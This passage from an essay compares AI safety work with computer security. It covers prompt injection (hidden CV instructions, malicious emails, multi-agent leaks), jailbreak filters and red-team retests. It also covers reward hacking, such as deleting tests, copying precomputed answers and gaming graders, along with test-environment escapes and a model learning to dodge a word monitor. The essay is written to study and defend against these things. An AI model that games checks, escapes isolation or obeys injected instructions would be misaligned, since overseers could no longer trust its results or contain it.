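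Healey and Jain's reasoning implies that this is good news, but it assumes that defenders are also patching faster, and Verizon found them patching more slowly. Breaking in through a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed may take no more skill than using a stolen password. Attackers also still use stolen passwords. The 13% counts only the first step of a breach, and Passwork, which sells password-management software, notes that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches. Mandiant's figure for how long intruders went undetected also rose slightly, from 11 days to 14, though victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%.

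The harm from attacks has not fallen. Healey and Jain cite the research firm Cyentia, which found that a typical company was 3.7 times as likely to have a security incident as in 2008, and that the median loss from an incident was about 15 times as high. Some of this growth has little to do with how well engineers write software. Companies now keep far more of their business on computers, so a break-in can cost more even if break-ins are harder, and ransomware has given criminals a direct way to turn access into money. Healey and Jain also suggest that better defences drive out the weakest attackers and leave "fewer but fiercer predators".

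The averages also combine opposite trends. Since 2008, the chance of an incident has fallen by a third for the largest companies and doubled for small ones.

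## AI defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks

Some AI safety work deals with outside attackers, as computer security does, so it is the easiest to compare with the software defences. The closest match is *prompt injection*, in which an AI system obeys an instruction contained in text it reads. For example, if a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, an applicant could hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might do so.

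Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection because developers were making the same mistake again, joining trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, trace the mistake back to payphones, which used a tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so people could use it to make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, where no sound from a caller could imitate them.

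Fooling an AI that scores CVs wastes an interview slot, but fooling an AI *agent*, which uses tools such as email and payment systems for its owner, could make it send private files to a stranger or transfer money.

### Why a language model has no parameterized query

A parameterized query is safe because the database settles what the command is before it uses any outside data. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A database treats commands differently from data, but a language model only predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can label part of that text as data, but the label only influences the prediction and doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the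 text as data.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks attackers will always be able to confuse a language model. He therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the whole system can do, and warns against blocking lists of suspicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction. He also favours a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to its owner's private files, which is safe but rules out much of what people want an assistant to do.

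He also worries that companies are adding language models to their products before most developers understand the risk, as happened with SQL injection. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built vulnerable queries into many websites, and it took a decade of break-ins to change the defaults. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites, a more optimistic view than MITRE's ranking supports.

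### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

One remedy is to teach the model the missing distinction between instructions and data. In StruQ, an application submits its instructions and the outside data separately. A program then joins them with reserved separators and removes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a separator. The model still receives a single sequence of tokens, so Chen and colleagues trained it on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct response ignored it.

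In tests by Chen and colleagues, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ. It was less effective against automated attacks. On one model, it cut the success rate of one such method from 97% to 9%, and of another from 97% to 58%. Chen and colleagues described StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

Others developed the idea further. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy* ranks a developer's message above a user's, and a user's above the output of a tool. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) hides the instruction from one training example inside the data of another. The model answers each instruction, and training then makes it more likely to give the answer to the legitimate one. The finished model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

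*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign with attacks designed for each defence and plenty of computing power. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on a standard benchmark had been 2%, and the new attack raised it to 96%.

More recent commercial models do better, at least against human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. The contest gave attackers a full view of the conversation, which real attackers often lack.

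An attack success rate of 0.5% is still a risk because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and reuse what works. Willison makes the same point about security in general, calling a 99% success rate for defences "a failing grade". SQL injection wouldn't be considered a solved problem if parameterized queries failed against one in every hundred attacks.

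Training therefore makes attacks harder without enforcing a rule. It is still worth having when it costs nothing to run, but a company shouldn't rely on it to protect a bank account that an agent can access.

### CaMeL on an email task

The other remedy is to assume that a model reading untrusted text may be fooled, and to limit the consequences. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant made of two models: a *privileged* model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

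*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, which builds on this pattern. Carlini is a co-author, as is Kern, whose typed interfaces had removed injection bugs from Google's software.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

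1. **The privileged model writes a program.** It sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. In simplified form, its program might be:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

2. **An interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is ordinary software, with no language model in it. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outsider.
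3. **The quarantined model reads the email.** It has to return something in the form of an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because this model can't send anything and the program has no step for forwarding the inbox.
4. **The interpreter checks the address before sending.** The address came from the email, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted too. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the message goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask the user or block the message.

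The fourth step is CaMeL's main improvement on Willison's original pattern. A malicious email could still fool the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Here the attacker would only receive a meeting reminder, but if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a contract, the attacker would get the contract. Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with noticing this flaw in his design.

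CaMeL comes close to a parameterized query for agents. The agent's program is complete before any untrusted text arrives, so the text can supply values but can't add a command. The defence works even though the quarantined model, which reads that text, is no harder to fool than before.

This makes it possible to prove properties of the system without knowing how its models will behave. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs about the two-model design. In one example, the assistant has access to private notes and a public email, and the interpreter treats any answer based on the notes as private. The proof shows that outsiders learn nothing about the notes, whatever the quarantined model does. This guarantee holds if an attacker sees only which tool the interpreter refused, but fails if the attacker can see the contents of the refused requests.

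### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 35 goals for attackers. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the ordinary tasks. They work at a security company that was proposing its own additions to CaMeL, so they had a reason to stress its limits, but later tests also found that CaMeL substantially reduced task completion.

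CaMeL can complete far fewer tasks when the policy checks in step four are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 37.5% of them with its policies on and about twice as many with them off, though some attacks then succeeded. Their own system, Randori, matched the higher completion rate with its policies on and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The test was small and covered only one area, and Garby and colleagues designed Randori, but the result suggests that much of CaMeL's drop in completed tasks comes from its particular design and that engineers can reduce it.

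CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's official code for its own comparison, notes that CaMeL has substantial overhead because a single task can require writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

Some of the lost usefulness is harder to recover. If a user says "Do whatever the building manager's email asks", the right actions depend on the email, but the privileged model has to write its program without reading the email. It can plan for a few likely requests, but not for one it didn't anticipate. The user is asking the assistant to obey an outsider's text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly recommend giving up some usefulness for security. Their designs protect agents by making them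 unable to carry out arbitrary tasks.

Writing the policies is a second difficulty. The rule that untrusted text can't add a step is the same for every application, so engineers can build it once. But somebody has to decide who may receive which documents, and the answer differs from one company to another, as it does for the photo albums in the earlier example of a logic error. *SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, security depends on people writing every policy correctly and completely. Under a cautious policy, the system often asks the user for approval, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

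*CaMeLoT* (2026) finds that CaMeL also has no natural way to express rules about a whole task. For example, CaMeL can check whether an assistant is allowed to cancel a meeting, but it can't easily require that every cancelled meeting eventually gets a new date.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so it can't help someone who pastes in a malicious prompt. Tallam and Miller add that it controls the agent's actions but doesn't inspect the text that the agent shows the user. A misleading email can still lead to a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. Information can also leak indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes to run.

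Garby and colleagues found bugs in CaMeL's interpreter that caused it to fail to track which values were untrusted. These bugs resemble mistakes in unsafe Rust. The researchers formally defined how their own interpreter should behave and proved that it behaves that way, which rules out this kind of bug.

### When one agent hands work to another

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent divides a task among several others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a system is safe if every agent runs CaMeL. They planted a malicious instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a system of three agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The system sent the summary to both the colleague and an outside address.

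CaMeL tracked untrusted data within each agent, but not between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with two or more agents and one untrusted source of data has this weakness. Their solution, *multi-CaMeL*, gives agents separate channels for trusted instructions and untrusted data, much as phone companies had separated control signals from callers' voices. The interpreter blocks anything in the data channel from entering the instruction channel.

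They then split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, but the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Running CaMeL separately in each agent reduced the average to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a model as good as GPT-5.5 no longer needs CaMeL. Their attacks came from a fixed list, and the attackers couldn't adapt. Meta-SecAlign had also looked nearly perfect on AgentDojo's fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues tried new ones. The zero for multi-CaMeL has the same weakness as a measurement, but there is also an argument that new wording shouldn't help an attacker if the interpreter works as intended. For now it doesn't always do so, because multi-CaMeL inherits some of the tracking flaws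 that Garby and colleagues found.

Better models lost less usefulness. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models are better at writing a program that covers what might happen. However, these tests ran without data policies, and turning those on had halved CaMeL's completion rate in the banking tests. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.

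Untrusted text can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. If the program books one hotel when a review is good and another when it is bad, a fake review can determine which hotel it books. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, citing *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer. No rule about commands will stop people from lying in reviews, but the attacker can only trigger choices that the program already allowed.

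### Filters against jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help it was trained or filtered to refuse. Systems like CaMeL offer no protection because they trust only the user, who is the attacker in this case. The forbidden result is also harder to define. An interpreter can check whether an address is on a list, but no simple check can determine whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Developers have to train another model to judge that, and it can make mistakes.

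The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing what is and isn't allowed, uses language models to generate many examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model produces it. The main aim is to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most dangerous questions in a subject, such as biological or chemical weapons. The first version refused 0.38% of real queries and needed 23% more computing power, which made it expensive to use widely.

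*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers found weaknesses in that design and describes three successors. The first replaces the separate checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The second runs a lightweight classifier on everything and passes only what it flags to a better one. The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity when it answers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

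Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make each version answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
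| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.05% | 3.5 |

The final version uses much less computation than the older design, but it is less certain that it is more secure, because one jailbreak is too few to measure a rate. If it were no better than the older design, testers would have found between three and four jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together give stronger evidence, with eight jailbreaks where the old rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is still rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds and the classifiers protected different models.

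Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from something other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real queries.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Nobody in the programme had found one that fully answered all eight questions for the two-classifier version either. But according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one for the final version is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

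Like memory tagging, these filters leave the underlying weakness in place. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the filter can reach it. But getting past the filter may take time and also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the older filters. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

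Jan Leike, whose case for improving safeguards incrementally appeared at the start, co-wrote the paper, and the filters are a good example of what he recommends. Each design responded to failures in the previous one, and the later ones were harder to beat and cheaper to run. Microsoft's mitigations improved in a similar way. But the first filters date only from 2025, so it is too early to call this a lasting gain.

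### How long experts need

Estimates from outside the AI companies also suggest that jailbreaks have become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase.

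Davies, one of the institute's researchers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But the protection is uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, presumably because companies have concentrated on biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The institute's testers eventually jailbroke every system they tried.

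Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but still less than a day's work for an expert. Mark Dowd's estimate for attacking Internet Explorer 11 in 2017 was two to four weeks. A universal jailbreak is also reusable, so one expert's seven hours could serve many people with no expertise, much as the Coruna exploit kit ended up with ordinary criminals. When the company that runs a closed model learns of a new jailbreak, it can at least update its filter for every user at once, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

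For deliberate attacks, these figures also give little support to the objection that AI isn't comparable to computer security because neural networks often become more robust as they grow. Davies reports that general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, and attributes the improvements to engineering effort. In the prompt injection contest, resistance similarly depended more on who had trained a model, and how, than on its ability. If so, companies can't count on a more capable model being safer unless they keep paying for the engineering.

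### Ten years of adversarial machine learning

Researchers tried to make neural networks withstand attackers long before chatbots. Nicholas Carlini tells this history in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years before the talk, a paper had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give almost any answer. In his example, a model that correctly identified a photo of a cat with 88% confidence became 99% confident that the altered photo showed guacamole.

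Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Many proposed defences that didn't work, and Carlini built much of his career on showing this. He describes one defence from a leading security conference whose classifier was right 92% of the time on ordinary images but 5% of the time under his attack. To answer the complaint that he is choosing bad papers, he also plots the best results on a standard test. Accuracy under attack seemed to be rising steadily when he and others looked at the trend in 2020, but it levelled off over the next four years.

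This is closer than any of the software cases to the claim that security never converged. Even bug-by-bug patching reduced the number of old bugs in OpenBSD. But Carlini points out that the field had chosen an unusually hard problem, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and can alter every part of the image. Most attackers of a commercial chatbot know much less about the model.

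He expects defences to be harder to test for language models than for image models. An expert can find out in about two days whether an image defence works, by searching for the model's mistakes with the same mathematical method used to train it. He says nobody knows how to do this reliably for language models, and nobody has a formula that identifies every answer explaining how to build a bomb. Text offers attackers far fewer possible inputs than images do, so defending language models might be easier, but researchers would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

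In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Defences of every type tested failed. Two methods that use extra wording to keep a model on its task had let through about 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Two defences against jailbreaks failed in 98% and 100% of cases. Of four filters that look for prompt injection, three let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people beat the defence in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

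The retest also has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that fails 95% of the time against these attackers might still stop most amateurs, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for this. They didn't test Constitutional Classifiers, which had far more money and testing behind them than a typical academic defence, or CaMeL, which several of the team had helped to create.

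All 12 defences relied on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. CaMeL follows this advice, since its main rule holds even when an attacker completely fools the quarantined model. Nobody has found a similar way to avoid the problem for jailbreaks, where the defence is the model's judgement about what is harmful.

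Carlini also studied attackers because, he argues, they reveal the worst a system can do. If an attacker can't make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance.

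## AI safety work on failures of the model itself

Unlike prompt injections and jailbreaks, some failures need no attacker, because the fault is in what the model has learned. For example, a model may flatter its user, state something false despite having learned the truth, or cheat on a task.

A model's own faults are harder to prevent by construction than flaws in ordinary code. When a programmer wrote a line that joined a customer's name to a database query, Google's compiler could reject it and every line like it. A model's habit of flattery comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, and no compiler can pick out the ones responsible. The best software defences lasted because engineers could define the failure in advance and have a machine enforce the rule. For a model's own faults, the definition and the enforcement have to come from the tests that guide its training or from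 the software around it.

### Training away observed failures

The most direct approach resembles patching. Developers notice a bad behaviour, put together examples of better behaviour, and train the model on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do this work themselves. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and concealing uncertainty, and defined each one by a set of existing benchmarks.

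For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor, and a run could last 48 hours. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model, and a separate check disqualified methods that made the small model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

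The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of tests before training and 85% after, training closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, and that mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

In one of the deception methods, an agent worked with Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, which correctly gives Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally. It may answer Sydney if the user offers a tip for a welcome answer or supplies a document containing that mistake. Training it to ignore all such added text would also make it ignore legitimate instructions, such as a request for a short answer. So the agent built pairs of examples that were identical except for whether the added statement was true. The model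 could distinguish them only by checking the statement against what it had already learned.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than the untrained model on almost every test with Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

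The methods generalised only when the agents had to satisfy several different benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave one team a single prompt injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, also improved their own scores but made almost no difference on average to the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Elspood's client had the same problem with a filter that caught last year's attack but missed the next one.

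Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods may be no safer than those in the middle of the rankings. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 on the Petri audit, where lower is safer, while the winning method scored 5.7 and the worst methods scored about 8. Most of the real improvement seems to have come early, although the researchers audited too few methods to be sure.

They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, so no independent test confirmed the result.

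Nothing enforces the better behaviour once training ends. The model has only become less likely to misbehave, whereas a parameterized query works the same way every time. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through. The results are promising for failures that people can already measure, but a study that ran for days or weeks can't show that the gains will last.

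### Removing the opportunity to cheat

Developers can also keep a model from learning to cheat during training. Much of an agent's training consists of tasks that a program marks automatically. In *reward hacking*, the agent gets full marks without doing the task, for example by deleting a test that its code would fail. Training then reinforces the cheating. The harm may extend beyond these tasks, because in some earlier experiments, models trained to cheat also became more deceptive in unrelated situations.

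Cheating is often easy. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five collections. The models found ways to cheat on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark.

Simple precautions can greatly reduce cheating by models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models a set of tasks and did not ask them to cheat. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching a large log. Thaman then restricted which files the models could reach, protected the grader and checked each step. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed.

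All 13 models, including two that had never cheated on the standard versions, cheated more when the honest solution took more work. Thaman expects protections like these to help less as models improve, unless developers keep updating the protections.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much repeated repair could reduce cheating. They first moved the grader into a separate sandbox, so that an agent could submit its work but couldn't tamper with the grading program. One copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then searched for ways to cheat, and another copy fixed the flaws that the first one found. After up to 15 rounds, the researchers had stronger models attack the repaired system. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks.

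| | Original | After isolating the grader | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating succeeds, no help given | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating succeeds, given known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating succeeds, given the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation made most of the known tricks useless. Its rule, "the agent may not change the grader," resembles those that worked in software because it applies to every task and the operating system can enforce it. But an agent that could read the grader's code still cheated almost every time by submitting work that passed the checks without serving their purpose. As with logic errors in ordinary software, no general rule covers this kind of cheating, because what counts as doing the task differs from one task to the next.

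The success rate with the grader's code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds but took 13 more to reach 63.1%, so the later repairs were closer to bug-by-bug patching. The repeated rounds were still worthwhile, because Opus 5 succeeded at least 72.5% of the time when Zeng and colleagues instead collected attacks in advance and repaired everything at once.

A stricter grader can also reject honest work, like the database filter that rejected anyone named O'Brien. Zeng and colleagues therefore accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Without these checks, the share of honest attempts that passed dropped to 71.2%.

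Companies already train models this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes developers repairing their coding environments until their own attacking agent could find no successful exploit. That is a sensible place to stop, but resisting the company's own attacker is weak evidence that the environments are secure. A stronger attacker may still succeed, as Opus 5 did against many of the graders that the weaker Luna had helped to repair.

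Researchers can measure cheating more reliably if they design tasks to reveal it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that a simple program can tell when an agent uses one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made coding tasks impossible to solve honestly, so any agent that passes must have cheated. They found that stronger models generally cheated more. This suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve, though a tendency to cheat on impossible tasks may not predict behaviour on ordinary ones.

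### Formal guarantees and the missing specification

The most ambitious proposal would give AI systems something like Rust's borrow checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes its three parts. A *world model* predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may instead prove something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

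For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require it to stay above a safe minimum. The verifier would approve only a controller proven to meet this requirement. Nobody would have to foresee how the AI might go wrong, since the proof would cover every dose it could choose. This approach has both features that made the best software defences last.

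Unlike an insulin pump, a general assistant has no single main job or number to monitor, and a verifier can't check "do no harm." Even small specifications are difficult to write, as CaMeL's data policies showed.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticises the world model. He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it protects people only as far as the symbols match the physical world. Rust's guarantees hold up so well because programmers can describe a computer's memory exactly. A proof that an AI's chemistry advice would never hurt anyone would need descriptions of the human body and society in similar detail, which nobody can write.

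Supporters can reply that a partial guarantee is still useful and that AI systems may help write the models and specifications. People would still have to check that the AI had written down what they meant.

The 2026 proofs for the two-model assistant and for Garby and colleagues' interpreter are narrower progress. They cover how the software around a model handles data, which is much easier to specify than harm, but they don't cover whether the model is honest.

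### Isolating agents

Isolation doesn't require anyone to define what is wrong with the model. Like Chrome's sandbox, it is designed on the assumption that something will go wrong, and it limits the damage. The failure is an agent reaching a system it has no permission to use, and operating systems and networks can block that regardless of why the agent tried.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into outside computer systems, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the company's cases to a misconfigured test environment. A misconfigured barrier is a different problem from one that a clever model has defeated. Samsung's image library had a similar weakness because nobody had applied well-known defences. Companies can reduce this risk by blocking outside connections by default and requiring someone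 to approve each one.

They also have to notice when isolation fails. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. A record of no known escapes is therefore weak evidence that isolation works. Planned tests in which a model tries to escape a copy of the real enclosure would give a better measure.

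AI companies do have one advantage over most software makers, in that they control every copy of a model they haven't released. No company could have paused every copy of a vulnerable file-transfer product, but Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

As with CaMeL, the protection is limited by the access an agent needs to do what people want. An agent that manages someone's email, for example, needs access to that email. Isolation also can't make an agent's work trustworthy. If a model writes faulty code inside a perfect sandbox and an engineer installs it on a live server, the fault reaches the server even though the sandbox worked. XBOW's escape from Chrome also showed that AI agents can now find holes in some of the best sandboxes.

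### Whether training is an adversary

Some AI researchers, including Quintin Pope, think the comparison with security is misleading. Pope argues that the mathematics of training isn't an adversary. A hacker studies a defence and looks for a way around it, whereas a training process adjusts numbers to improve a score. Pope accepts that developers would need to think like security engineers if they had already created a misaligned AI, because it might work against them. But he sees the main task as learning how to train an AI that doesn't exploit flaws in its instructions, and researchers face no adversary while they study that.

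Pope also thinks they have made enormous progress. He cites a study of RoBERTa, an early language model. After training on little text, RoBERTa tended to learn new tasks through superficial shortcuts, but after training on much more, it relied on the grammar that the examples were meant to teach.

One critic replied to Pope that training may be neutral, but it searches for whatever scores best. If cheating scores best, training will tend to find it, and the resulting AI may be an adversary even though the training process wasn't. So developers need to look for flaws in the reward before training. Pope and the critic agree about the mathematics but disagree about how many of the rewards developers might choose would lead to a misaligned AI.

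An experiment supports the critic. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model to answer simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A deliberate flaw in the reward gave extra credit for words like "actually" and "indeed". A monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised the answers the monitor caught, the model learned to say that a banana is *indeed* yellow. The model had 135 million parameters, far too few for anyone to suspect it of plotting, but ordinary training still exposed the gap in the filter, as elspood's attacks had.

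The August study gives some support to Pope's view, because training against several benchmarks also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen. By contrast, making an SQL filter block three attacks doesn't usually make it block a fourth. These results suggest that training can generalise well, but that a flaw in the score can do as much damage as an adversary.

Pope's argument is most relevant to training away failures. It also applies to graders, but because he emphasizes the training process so heavily, it gives developers a reason to improve them. It has little bearing on isolation, which exists for cases where training has already gone wrong. Formal guarantees don't depend on it either, because a valid proof would hold whether or not the model was an adversary.

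### Failures that iteration can't see

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, challenges the optimistic case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He accepts that iteration works in most technical fields, but reasons that if it works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the situations where it doesn't. This is an argument about where to put effort, and it doesn't establish that those situations are likely, though Wentworth clearly thinks some of them are.

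Two widely discussed causes of failure are the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares fear and an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. Wentworth spends more time on failures that need neither. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the customers' problems remain. He thinks training a model on human approval works the same way. It may fix some problems, but it also selects for mistakes that people overlook.

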